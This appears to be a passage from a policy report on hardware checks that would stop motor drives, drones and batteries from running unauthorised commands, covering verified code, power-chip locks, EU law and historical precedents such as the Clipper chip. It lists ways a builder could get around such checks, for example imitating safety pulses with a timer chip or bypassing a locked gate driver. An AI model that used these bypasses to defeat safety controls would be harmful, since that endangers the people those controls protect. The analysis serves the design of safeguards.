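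Small proof-based checkers already exist. Fisher and colleagues list one called RockSalt, which tests whether machine code stays inside a sandbox, an area of the system that the code may not leave. RockSalt has about 100 lines of code, with 10,000 lines of proof that it works correctly, and checks a million instructions a second. At that rate, it would take a tenth of a second to check a 250 KB microcontroller program, which contains roughly 100,000 instructions, though a small chip would probably be much slower.

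Staying in a sandbox is a simple rule, and more ambitious rules need far longer proofs. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof that the code does what its specification requires. According to Banegas and colleagues, a small device may have only 64 KB of working memory and 500 KB of permanent memory for all its software, so a proof on that scale would not fit. A server could check the proof instead and sign the program, but the chip would then be back to checking a signature, and the device's owner would have to trust whoever runs the server.

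Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid this, because they can be short even for long computations. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) reports that checking one took about 11 milliseconds on the MK6C, a communications unit for vehicles, and 2 milliseconds on a laptop, which is close to the time a good signature test takes. But the MK6C is probably much more powerful than a motor drive's microcontroller, and those proofs authenticated messages, a much smaller claim than "this program never runs the motor too fast".

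Even a perfect proof shows only that a program follows the rule as written. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* gives an example from Bryan Parno, then at Microsoft Research. A programmer who wants to sort a list might require that no item in the output be larger than the next one. A program that was given 7, 3, 5 and returned 1, 2 would satisfy that rule, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Similarly, a drive would satisfy the rule "never exceed 1,500 revolutions per minute" if it never turned the motor, or if it ran the motor backwards at 1,500.

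Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the rules, with help from AI. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) says that proofs leave people much less code to inspect, but concedes that a mistake in inspecting the rest can still have serious consequences.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything underneath the program. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but they lay in a part the proof did not yet cover and in its model of the hardware. In the part the proof did cover, Regehr's group spent about six years of processor time and found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler. This is unusually direct evidence that proofs work, but an attacker would look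 for bugs in what a proof leaves out or assumes.

### What the drone trials showed

The best evidence that verified code can hold off determined attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. HACMS rebuilt the software of a hobbyist quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. At the start, DARPA gave professional hackers, the Red Team, six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. Fisher and colleagues report that the Red Team found serious flaws in every vehicle. The hackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

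The engineers gave the quadcopter a Cortex-M4 chip and rewrote most of its software in languages that rule out common memory errors. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) puts the rewritten part at about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. They proved that the drone discards any message that is malformed or lacks authentication, and that any valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The second guarantee is needed because a drone that ignored every message would satisfy the first. The Red Team then had another six weeks and could not break in, although its members had attended the design meetings, according to Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

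In the next phase the engineers used seL4 to divide each vehicle's mission computer into partitions. Unverified camera software ran in one, and the code for communicating with the ground and directing the flight ran in another. DARPA gave the Red Team full administrator rights in the camera partition and asked it to break out. The team destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight but could not affect anything the drone needed to fly. It also failed to break out on Little Bird, and by DARPA's account it tried again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board. Fisher told Quanta Magazine that the result was consistent with the proofs but that it was good to check.

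In August 2021 DARPA let anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention try to break into the quadcopter, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that nobody succeeded.

Failed attacks by a few human teams are weaker evidence than the proofs, because a better attacker might look somewhere the testers did not. The proofs cover only what they model. From the start, DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attackers with physical access, reasoning that remote attacks can hit many machines at once. This scope suits the takeover case well but fits the build case badly, because a person building a device may have the chip on a workbench while trying to defeat the check. Physical tampering has defeated the protections in some chips already on the market.

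HACMS came closest to a built-in check in its last phase, when the engineers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other software to keep the aircraft, Little Bird, inside a set area. They tested it against a maintenance worker who loaded malware and against a camera that came with malware already installed. Neither attack could take the aircraft outside that area.

*Playing by the rules* describes similar monitors that a group at Virginia Tech built into a drone's hardware. The drone carries a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The group writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic, which can express statements such as "always" and "until", and software turns the formula into its own small circuit. If the drone approaches a boundary without slowing enough, the circuit takes over and makes it hover or land. The circuits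 run separately from the drone's software, so they should keep working even after a hacker has taken over that software. Their weak point is that they receive GPS coordinates only once a second. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 15 metres between readings, so it has to start braking at least that much earlier.

A geofence doesn't stop a valid command to open the parachute in mid-climb. Amorim and colleagues therefore combined seL4's partitions with a monitor that checks every incoming command, its values, and the order in which commands arrive. The partitions prevent hacked network software from bypassing the monitor, and the monitor stops harmful commands from a hacked ground station. They tested the design only in simulation, but it is still a useful model for the motor drive, which faces the same two dangers.

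Verifying code takes a lot of work. By Fisher and colleagues' count, the seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and 11 more proving it correct, not counting nine spent on better proof tools. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to write code and proof together and to verify only the parts that security depends on. A motor drive's check would be much smaller than a kernel. Researchers have verified about 400 lines of code for one of its main parts, hashing and authenticating messages, and that code ran as fast as the equivalent in a widely used library.

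seL4 itself would not fit most motor drives, because it depends on memory-management hardware that small microcontrollers usually lack. HACMS ran it on the mission computer and gave the flight controller a much simpler verified system. The follow-up work has also stayed with larger machines. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the US Air Force would use tools of this kind on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a wider set of projects on working military equipment, each lasting about two years, partly to find out how much time, money and expertise the methods require. The seL4 Foundation reports a simulated surveillance mission in which seL4 hosted the existing control software for several drones without any changes to it.

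### What the chips already have

Many microcontrollers already contain the hardware a check would need. Several large vendors sell chips with TrustZone, an Arm design that divides the processor into a secure side and an ordinary side. Code on the ordinary side can't access memory or circuits that the chip's maker or user has assigned to the secure side. If the pulse generator belonged to the secure side, the drive's main program would have to go through the checking code to make any change to the motor.

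Microchip's start-up software can use either an accelerator inside the microcontroller or a secure element for signatures and keys. A secure element is a separate small chip that stores keys and does the cryptography itself. It takes 40 to 100 milliseconds to check a signature, however slow the main processor is.

The equipment maker holds the keys for these features. If a built-in check could also refuse the owner, someone else would hold the keys, but the check would need very little new circuitry.

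Device makers usually have to switch these features on themselves. Reliable figures on how many do are hard to find, but the start-up delay may be one reason some don't. Microchip calculates that hashing a 250 KB program takes about half a second on a processor running 100 million instructions a second. Adding the signature test brings the total delay to 0.56 seconds with a secure element, or 4.7 seconds with generic software. On a processor running 16 million instructions a second, the total with generic software is 29 seconds. Microchip considers start-up times of 4 to 29 seconds too long for most devices. Optimised software would greatly shorten the signature test, but not the time to hash the program.

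Memory is less of an obstacle. In the update system that Banegas and colleagues measured, cryptography took up less than 15% of a program of about 50 KB. Managing keys may deter small manufacturers more, because a firm that loses its private key can no longer update any of the devices it has sold.

Experience with drones suggests that making good protection available does not ensure that people use it. The HACMS team released the quadcopter's software publicly, yet Amorim and colleagues say that few have adopted its autopilot. They also cite studies in which drone software maintainers regarded few of the reported command flaws as problems and fixed even fewer. If vendors made the check optional, a motor-drive manufacturer would have even less reason to enable it, since it protects outsiders more than customers. A vendor that wanted the check to work in the field would have to switch it on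 permanently at the factory.

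## Whether power chips could carry the check

Anyone who builds or rebuilds a machine can get around a check inside the microcontroller by fitting a different microcontroller, because the power chips act on pulses from any source. If the power chips also needed an authorisation to work, swapping the microcontroller alone would not be enough.

### From the supply to the motor

In a motor drive, current from the mains first passes through diodes, which turn it into direct current at several hundred volts. It then flows through the six power transistors and into the motor's windings. The diodes let current through in one direction and have no control input. Each transistor is controlled through its gate, and in the type that most mid-sized drives use, about 15 volts on the gate turns the transistor on. A plain transistor has no memory, clock or logic, so it turns on whether the 15 volts comes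 from an authorised signal or a bench supply.

The gate drivers that supply those 15 volts are more promising. They already contain some logic, such as the over-current shut-off, and many have an enable input that can hold the output off. Texas Instruments' *Motor Drive and Control Solutions* also describes pre-drivers, which put gate drivers, current sensing and protection in one package, and integrated motor drivers, which add the transistors. Either may include control logic.

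A gate driver with a check would keep its output off until it had verified a signature. Most gate drivers have only a pulse input and no data connection, but a locked driver could read the pulses as data. A 64-byte (512-bit) signature would take about 50 milliseconds to send at ten thousand pulses a second. The driver would also need memory for a public key and, to block replays, either a stored sequence number or a way to send out a random challenge.

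Once unlocked, the driver would respond to any pulses, including harmful ones, unless it also enforced a limit. It could enforce one without relying on the microcontroller. The on-time in each pulse stream rises and falls once per cycle of the voltage on the winding, and the frequency of that cycle sets an ordinary motor's speed. A driver with a clock and a counter could in principle measure the frequency and shut off if it exceeded a signed maximum.

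The drawback is that a drive often has six separate gate drivers, and each would need its own key and checking circuit. Putting the check in something all six depend on, such as their power supply, would be cheaper. Industrial drives often already have a switch in that supply.

### Safe torque off

Safe torque off is a hardware function that stops a drive from producing torque, whatever its microcontroller does. It protects people who have to reach into a machine by preventing the motor from starting unexpectedly. Texas Instruments' *Safe Torque Off Systems Using TPLD* describes it as one of the most widely used safety features in motor drives and robots, and international standards for both refer to it.

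Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives (IEC 61800-5-2)* shows a typical circuit. The drive has two inputs, and the motor can run only while both carry about 24 volts. One input controls an electronic switch that feeds 3.3 volts to the logic side of all six gate drivers, and the other controls a switch that feeds the converter that makes their 15 volts. If either input drops below 10 volts, its switch opens, the transistors turn off and the motor coasts to a stop. If a part in one channel fails, the other channel can still stop the motor. Texas Instruments' *Design Smaller Safe Torque Off (STO) Systems* (2021) applies the same method to single chips that drive all three windings.

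The 24 volts reach the switches through filters and isolators, with no program in between, so malware in the drive's microcontroller can't restore the power. But the inputs respond to a plain voltage, without cryptography. Whoever controls the equipment supplying the 24 volts, usually the plant's safety controller, decides whether the motor can run.

A small unit with a public key, wired between the safety controller and the drive, could add the missing check. It would pass on the 24 volts only while it held a valid authorisation. The drive and its chips would not have to change, so the unit, unlike a new microcontroller design, could add the check to a drive that has been running for years. Plant operators and their regulators would then decide whether to add it, and the chip vendors would hardly matter.

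Someone at the cabinet could bypass the unit, though a wire from a 24-volt supply might not be enough. Safety controllers test the inputs by repeatedly dropping the voltage for less than a millisecond. In the Texas Instruments design, a microcontroller monitors these pulses. If none arrive for more than 4 milliseconds, it treats the input as stuck and shuts the motor off. However, a cheap timer chip could imitate the pulses because they contain no secret.

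Safe torque off is also only an off switch, and a fairly slow one. The design allows 10 milliseconds from the loss of the input to the transistors turning off, or 200 milliseconds in the worst case. A motor accelerating at 5,000 revolutions per minute each second would gain 50 revolutions per minute in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A speed limit therefore has to stay in a part that acts in every control period, such as the microcontroller or the gate driver.

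### Batteries that answer a challenge

Drones, mobile robots and insulin pumps run on batteries, and many battery packs already contain a chip that does cryptography, usually to prove that the pack is genuine. In a camera example from the chip distributor Macnica, the battery contains an Infineon chip with its own key pair and a certificate for its public key. The camera verifies the certificate and sends a challenge that only a chip with the matching private key can answer. Analog Devices' *Powering Confidence and Ensuring Authenticity in EV Batteries* describes a similar exchange between an electric car and its battery modules.

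Manufacturers have a commercial reason to pay for this. Synopsys' *How to Stop Inferior or Illegal Products*, a sales page, begins with the revenue that companies lose to sellers of cheaper compatible parts, and gives the example of a drone that rejects any battery that fails the test. But the drone runs the test, so an attacker who had taken over its software could skip it. To work as a safeguard, the battery would have to check the drone instead, and supply current only after the drone had presented a valid authorisation.

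One existing power chip, the BQ41z50, comes close to carrying the check. It estimates how much charge is left in a battery pack and protects the cells. Smith and Elder (2025), in *Implementation of Elliptic Curve Cryptography Authentication on TI Battery Fuel Gauges*, describe how it can prove its identity to a laptop and verify the laptop's. When the laptop asks to unlock the chip's settings, the chip sends it eight random bytes. The laptop adds a four-byte command, signs the two together and returns a 60-byte signature. The chip checks the signature against a stored public key and carries out the command only if the signature is valid. The random bytes change each time, so a recorded signature can't be reused later.

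The battery supplies current without a signature, which is only needed to unlock settings. But the chip already verifies signatures and sits beside the power path, so requiring one before the battery discharges would probably take more new firmware than new circuitry. Smith and Elder warn that nobody can recover a sealed chip without the matching private key. If discharge also depended on that key, a manufacturer that lost it could leave its customers with batteries that don't work. A drone would also need to finish the signature exchange before take-off, because a battery that cut out in the air would bring it down.

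Battery packs wear out much sooner than motor drives, so a new pack design would spread faster. But lithium cells contain no chip, and a person building a drone can connect bare cells directly.

### Who sells power chips

The power chip market is larger and less concentrated than the microcontroller market. TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Power Semiconductor Vendor Share* (2026) puts the 2025 automotive segment at about $13.2 billion, led by Infineon, then STMicroelectronics and Bosch. TechInsights' *Real-device and market insight behind efficiency, reliability, and scale* gives $14 billion for all power semiconductors in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, cars account for roughly a quarter of the annual total.

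That total includes two groups of parts. One is transistors, diodes and the modules that package them together, most of which cannot hold a check. Infineon had 17.4% of this group in 2024, according to an Omdia estimate it cites. All About Industries' *Breakthrough for Chinese manufacturers in the global power semiconductor market* reports that Infineon, STMicroelectronics and the American firm onsemi together hold around 40% of the power market, while the top three microcontroller vendors hold 58% of theirs.

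The other group, power ICs, includes the driver and power-management chips that could hold a check. Many of these are analog chips, and Texas Instruments is the largest analog vendor by most counts. Public figures for gate drivers alone are rare, but a trade dispute gives some indication. In September 2025 China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American gate drivers and interface chips, which connect electronic parts to each other. TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) reports that they averaged 41% of the Chinese market. The figure comes from the Chinese side of the dispute and combines the two kinds of chip, but it suggests that many Chinese machines contain American gate drivers. China agreed to end the investigation under a trade deal that autumn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic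 and Trade Relations* (2025).

TechInsights' *Automotive Power Semiconductor Market Share* (2025) ranks Texas Instruments third in automotive power chips for 2024, with about half of STMicroelectronics' revenue, though Bosch had taken third place a year later. A government that wanted power chips to carry the check would therefore have to deal with several firms it would already be approaching about microcontrollers.

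Chinese suppliers are advancing quickly, mainly in transistors and modules. Yole Group's *Power electronics in flux* lists four Chinese companies that entered the top 20 in 2024: CRMicro, Silan, BYD and CRRC. They are still small. All About Industries quotes Omdia figures for 2023 that give the carmaker BYD a 3.1% share of transistors and modules, compared with 17.7% for Infineon. But they grew in a year when most of the leaders lost revenue. Compound Semiconductor's *Power electronics at a turning point, says Yole*, which covers this year's edition of the same research, reports that Chinese firms are also expanding in industrial power modules. In August a Yole analyst described China as building "a power-electronics supply chain that answers to no one", as quoted in Compound Semiconductor's *xEV power chip market to hit 145b by 2031*.

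A plain Chinese transistor does not weaken a check in the gate driver, because plain transistors from Infineon would work just as well. Chinese gate drivers are the greater concern, since their makers already exist and are under pressure. According to TrendForce's report, Texas Instruments cut the prices of two of its gate drivers by about half between early 2022 and late 2024, and the Chinese makers' gross margins on such chips fell by almost 23% in 2024. The Chinese makers would welcome a rule that made the American product more expensive or less convenient.

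### What a second lock would add

In the takeover case, a check in the power chip guards against flaws in the microcontroller's check. An attacker who found a bug in the microcontroller's secure code could make it send any pulses, but the gate driver would still block them or hold them to its signed limit. This works only if the two chips depend on different private keys, since otherwise one stolen key would defeat both.

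Infineon sells power modules, drivers and microcontrollers to carmakers, according to Yole Group's *Infineon Technologies, NXP, and STMicroelectronics Face Rising Competition*. In the build case, such a vendor could design a gate driver that unlocks only for a microcontroller that proves it contains the check, much as a camera verifies that its battery is genuine. A builder who wanted an unchecked microcontroller would then need different gate drivers too. But the pulses that control the driver carry no signature, so the builder could keep a genuine microcontroller on the board to answer the challenges and run the motor from another chip.

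Every position on the power path has a simple bypass for someone with the machine open on a bench:

| Where the check sits | What it can block | How a builder could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply to the gate drivers | All torque, on or off only | Power the gate drivers from an ordinary supply |
| Gate driver | Pulses to one transistor or several | Use an older driver, or build one from a few small transistors |
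| Integrated motor driver | The whole motor | Use separate drivers and transistors |
| Battery protection chip | All power from the pack | Connect bare cells |

Someone assembling a few dangerous devices could easily find the handful of these substitutes they need, but a large manufacturer would struggle to replace even simple parts at short notice. In late 2025 a dispute interrupted supplies from Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic transistors and diodes. Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* reports that resuming those supplies became part of the trade deal between the American and Chinese presidents.

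The second lock would also be expensive for such cheap parts. TrendForce's report puts the price of one Texas Instruments interface chip at 1.13 yuan in late 2024, or about 16 US cents, so even a little memory and checking circuitry would noticeably raise the cost. Many more types of part would also have to change. The safe torque off design alone works with at least four gate driver models, and a motor of a different size or voltage may need others. Because of the keys, a factory would also have to authorise a new driver board each time it replaced a failed one, before the machine could run.

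Some motors need no power chips. An ordinary induction motor connected to the mains through a mechanical switch runs at one fixed speed, at most about 3,000 revolutions per minute on a 50-hertz supply. A builder who needs a higher or finely controlled speed usually needs a drive, so any check in a power chip would mainly affect machines with drives.

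## How competing vendors could be brought to adopt one check

The six largest vendors could all build the check, but none of them has a good reason to go first. If Infineon added a mandatory check on its own, it would have to adapt the check to each of its chip families, but lost sales would probably cost it more. A manufacturer choosing a chip for a motor drive could avoid the check, which would sometimes stop the motor from running, by buying a similar chip from NXP. If a tenth of Infineon's microcontroller revenue went to rivals for that reason, Infineon would lose about $510 million a year. The customers who left would be using chips without the check, so the public would gain little.

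Liability also deters vendors from adding a check. A vendor now sells a general-purpose part, and the equipment maker is responsible for what the machine does. If a vendor's check stopped a cooling pump at the wrong moment, the vendor would share the blame for the accident. A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets injured people claim from the maker of a faulty component. People hurt by a machine that the check should have stopped might also sue. A vendor that leaves the check out avoids both kinds of claim, at least until a law or a common standard makes its absence look like a defect.

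These problems shrink if every vendor adopts the check at the same time. Customers then have fewer other suppliers to switch to, and a vendor that follows a legal requirement has a better defence in court. Governments could bring about this joint adoption through product law, common standards or export rules.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to a law that binds every vendor. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to another device or a network. Components sold separately count as products in their own right, so a microcontroller has to comply before a manufacturer builds it into a drive. The Act applies wherever the vendor is based. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that British businesses can fall within it even though the UK has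 left the EU, and the same is true of American, Japanese and Chinese businesses.

How a vendor has to prove compliance depends on the chip:

| Chip | Category in the Act | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain microcontroller | Default | The vendor |
| Microcontroller with security-related functions | Important, class I | The vendor if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an independent body |
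| Tamper-resistant microcontroller | Important, class II | An independent body, or an EU certification scheme |
| Smartcard chip or secure element | Critical | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II |

The European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), an annex to the rules that define these categories, describes class I microcontrollers as chips with features such as encryption, secure key storage or a trusted execution environment. These features help secure something beyond the chip. Arm's TrustZone is a trusted execution environment, so the chips best suited to host a built-in check probably fall into class I. The Commission distinguishes tamper-resistant microcontrollers from secure elements by how well they resist attack.

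A motor drive does not fall under the stricter assessment just because it contains a class I microcontroller, so an independent body might examine the chip's security functions without checking whether the drive uses them. The drive still has to meet the Act's general requirements, which include secure default settings, security updates, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities on the day of sale. Its manufacturer has to keep fixing vulnerabilities for as long as people can expect to use the drive, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter.

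Breaking the main requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Infineon, with revenue of €14.7 billion, the maximum would be about €370 million. Authorities can also order a product off the market.

None of this restricts what a machine may do. The Act requires manufacturers to protect commands, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This covers a hacker who breaks into a plant and speeds up a centrifuge, but the Act doesn't stop the plant's owner from speeding it up to do harm, because the user has then authorised the command. One requirement does cover effects on others, since products must limit the damage they do to the availability of other devices' services, but it concerns networks, not physical harm.

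A built-in check might conflict with the Act. Manufacturers have to protect the availability of a product's essential functions, including after an incident, and a drive that stopped whenever it lost contact with its approver would make that difficult. A signed operating envelope that stays valid for days or a safe fallback speed would reduce the conflict.

The Act also leaves out some of the most relevant machines. It excludes insulin pumps and other medical devices, cars and other motor vehicles, marine equipment, certified aviation products and anything made solely for defence, most of which have their own EU rules. The Act would still cover a general-purpose microcontroller that a vendor sells to many industries.

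The European Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to add an action check to the Act. The Commission has delegated powers to move products between categories, set longer support periods and choose certification schemes, but it can't change the list of essential requirements. Authorities can act against a product that complies with the Act and still poses a significant cybersecurity risk to health or safety, but only one product at a time.

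Member states may not block the sale of a compliant product on matters the Act covers, so Germany probably could not demand an extra security feature in every microcontroller sold there. But they may set stricter requirements for buying or using products for specific purposes, if these are necessary and proportionate. A government could therefore require the check in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, for example, without regulating the chip market. Vendors would have a guaranteed customer for a checked chip and could still sell the ordinary one to everybody else.

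### Standards and certificates

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, which the Commission asks European standards bodies to write. A product that follows an officially recognised standard counts as meeting the requirements that standard covers. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, has drafts for both kinds of chip. Its *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) sets out a risk-based framework for class I. Its *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) covers class II chips that face attackers with "low but non-negligible attack potential", which is a modest standard of resistance for the build case.

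Certification schemes for chips already exist. The EU's scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) lists microcontrollers among the products EUCC can certify. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor states which security functions a product provides, and a laboratory tests that claim. Industry has its own schemes for connected devices, including PSA Certified, which Arm founded, and SESIP, from the standards body GlobalPlatform.

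These schemes could accommodate an action check with little change. Common Criteria lets a group of users or vendors write a protection profile, a shared set of security claims for one type of product. A profile for motor-control chips could require that no pulse leave the chip without a valid authorisation, and laboratories would test that claim as they test others. The European Commission has also amended EUCC to cover product series, which are products that offer similar security functions on different platforms. This would help vendors whose microcontrollers come in many variants.

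A certificate only confirms what a vendor has chosen to claim. Banks insist on certified chips for payment cards because fraud costs them money, but drive manufacturers have no such reason to insist on a certified action check.

### Why vendors can't simply agree

The vendors could not simply agree to sell only chips with the built-in check. EU and US law forbid competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, and these six firms sell most of the world's microcontrollers. If they agreed to stop selling microcontrollers without the check, they would be withdrawing a product their customers want.

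Standards get more lenient treatment. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally accept a standard if everyone affected can take part, the procedure is open, the technology is available on fair terms, and firms remain free to ignore it. The last condition is the problem here, because optional checks already fail for commercial reasons.

A safety motive would not by itself make an agreement between vendors legal under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that bring wider benefits, but the customers who bear the cost must get a fair share of those benefits. A drive manufacturer that buys the chips could reasonably object that it was paying to protect other people. In 2021 the European Commission fined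 Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed on features of their diesel exhaust systems, including the size of a fluid tank, and so avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between chip vendors to do more for safety than the law requires would be easier to defend, but their lawyers would still take that case into account.

A law removes most of this antitrust risk, because a firm that does what a statute requires is not conspiring with its rivals. Legislators would therefore have to require the check first, and the vendors could then meet in a standards body to work out how to build it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act follows this order, and it lets the European Commission write the technical specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver them.

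### Export conditions

Export law could require a licence for microcontrollers without the check and let vendors export those with it freely. Governments use similar conditions to control goods by their technical performance, and they don't need to inspect each shipment as long as most exporters stay below the threshold.

The governments of the United States, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands would have to take part. Because of STMicroelectronics, so would those of Switzerland, and of France and Italy, where the company has large plants. EU countries share a list of controlled goods, but each issues its own licences. If one of the seven countries stayed out, its vendor could win orders from the other vendors.

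The seven governments would probably have to act on their own rather than through the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did with chipmaking equipment. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Wassenaar is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and the United States has committed itself to controlling everything on its lists. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so a new entry for microcontrollers would need Russia's agreement.

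Export conditions also don't cover machines used in the vendor's own country. A vendor might put the check into every chip to avoid making two versions, but the law would not require it to. This is a serious gap in the takeover case, since an attacker may well choose a factory in the vendor's country.

### From a rule to a working chip

The Cyber Resilience Act is a useful guide to how long a law on action checks could take. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and the Parliament and Council signed it on 23 October 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (European Commission, 2025) added the technical descriptions of the chip categories on 28 November 2025. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, more than five years after the proposal. If a law on action checks were proposed at the beginning of 2027 and took equally long, it would apply from the spring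 of 2032.

Reporting duties took effect sooner, on 11 September 2026, less than two years after the signing, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) explains that when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, the manufacturer has to give an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month or once a fix is available. Component suppliers have to do this too. The duty applies even to products sold before the Act takes full effect, because reporting requires no change to the hardware.

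Hardware takes longer because a new chip needs close to a year to reach mass production at a foundry after the vendor has designed and tested it, and equipment makers then have to design their products around it. Vendors commonly promise to keep a microcontroller in production for ten years or more, because makers of industrial and medical machines don't want to redesign and recertify them. A law would have to override those promises or let vendors sell chips without the check for another decade.

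Two of the Act's exemptions would also cause problems in a law on action checks. Equipment sold before December 2027 has to meet the Act's requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, and identical spare parts are exempt. If a law on action checks copied these exemptions, a factory could keep repairing an unchecked drive with unchecked boards until the drive wore out.

### The Clipper chip

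The United States has tried once before to get a government-designed control into other people's electronics. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Every chip carried its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves. The standards agency NIST and the Treasury were each to hold one half, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. At the start of each call, the chip sent a data field. Police who had obtained both halves of the chip's key could use that field to recover the key for that call.

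NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* made the scheme an official standard in February 1994, but private firms did not have to use it. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, later summarised the objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. He asks why criminals would choose a system the government had announced it could decrypt, how the government would protect the key database, and why industry would buy special hardware when ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt calls in software.

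The government did win over one important vendor, AT&T. According to a February 1993 government paper published by EPIC (1993), AT&T was expected to have produced 10,000 telephone encryptors by April using the standard DES cipher, which gave the government no special access. Blaze's Flickr page, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, says these units were "quickly recalled" after the Clipper announcement and that AT&T then sold a Clipper model. *Clipper Chip*, a wiki page at Hochschule Campus Wien, reports that this was the only Clipper product, that AT&T delivered a few thousand to US government agencies, and that the project had ended by 1996. The Clipper standard remained in place until October 2015.

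Persuading the main vendor did not help when customers could go elsewhere. Crypto Museum attributes the collapse to free encryption programs such as PGP and Nautilus, which appeared partly in response to Clipper. The Vienna page puts more weight on public anger and a technical flaw that Blaze published in 1994. The receiving chip tested the access field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user trying random strings would find one that passed after about 65,536 ($2^{16}$) attempts on average, and could then use the strong encryption without giving police access. A 64-byte signature is far too long to guess this way, but the episode shows that a check is much harder to design when the person holding the device wants to defeat it, as in the build case.

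### Speed limits in GPS receivers

A control on satellite navigation receivers has lasted much better. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles, covers airborne receivers that can work at speeds above 600 metres a second, according to slides from the US Office of Space Commerce (2022). The United States applies this control through separate lists for military and civilian receivers, and requires an export licence for receivers on either.

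That speed is about 2,160 kilometres an hour, more than twice as fast as an airliner. Almost no civilian customer needs it, so a manufacturer can avoid the licence requirement, and lose hardly any sales, by programming its ordinary receivers to stop working at high speed. The receiver already calculates its speed, so it can apply the limit without a key, an approver or an outside connection, and its owner will probably never know the limit exists.

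Someone who can write receiver software can leave the limit out, so it obstructs missile builders without stopping them. There is no good measure of how many it has obstructed. The limit's survival shows that a limit can last in a mass-market product, but not that this one works.

Motor drives have a similar limit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, another association of exporting countries, controls exports of precise drives that can supply a motor at 600 hertz or more, because centrifuges that enrich uranium need high frequencies. Many manufacturers therefore use software to cap their ordinary drives just below 600 hertz, and the group also controls software that removes such a cap. A two-pole motor can still turn at almost 36,000 revolutions per minute under the cap, so the limit affects few factories. This is the closest existing rule to a built-in check in a motor drive, and export law produced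 it without any agreement among chip vendors.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones, voluntarily introduced flight restrictions in 2013. In an updated version described by Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, such as those around airports, and warned the user through an app. By default, it would not take off in those areas or fly into them, but users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of them.

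On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly-zone restrictions in the United States with warnings. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* lists airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House among the places DJI's software had kept drones from entering. DJI had begun making similar changes in Europe the year before. Because the limit was in software, an update was enough to remove it from drones people already owned.

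DJI gives several reasons for no longer blocking US users' flights. Regulators made operators responsible, and in more than a decade none made geofencing mandatory. They chose other tools, such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, DJI's policy chief argued that Remote ID gives the authorities what they need to enforce the rules. DJI also says its maps didn't always match the official American ones.

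DJI's most telling complaint is that a pilot could get instant approval from the aviation authority to fly near an airport, then have to wait while DJI's staff reviewed a separate application and issued an unlocking licence. This left a private company deciding whether emergency services could fly, and DJI says the problem was worst for public safety agencies on lifesaving work.

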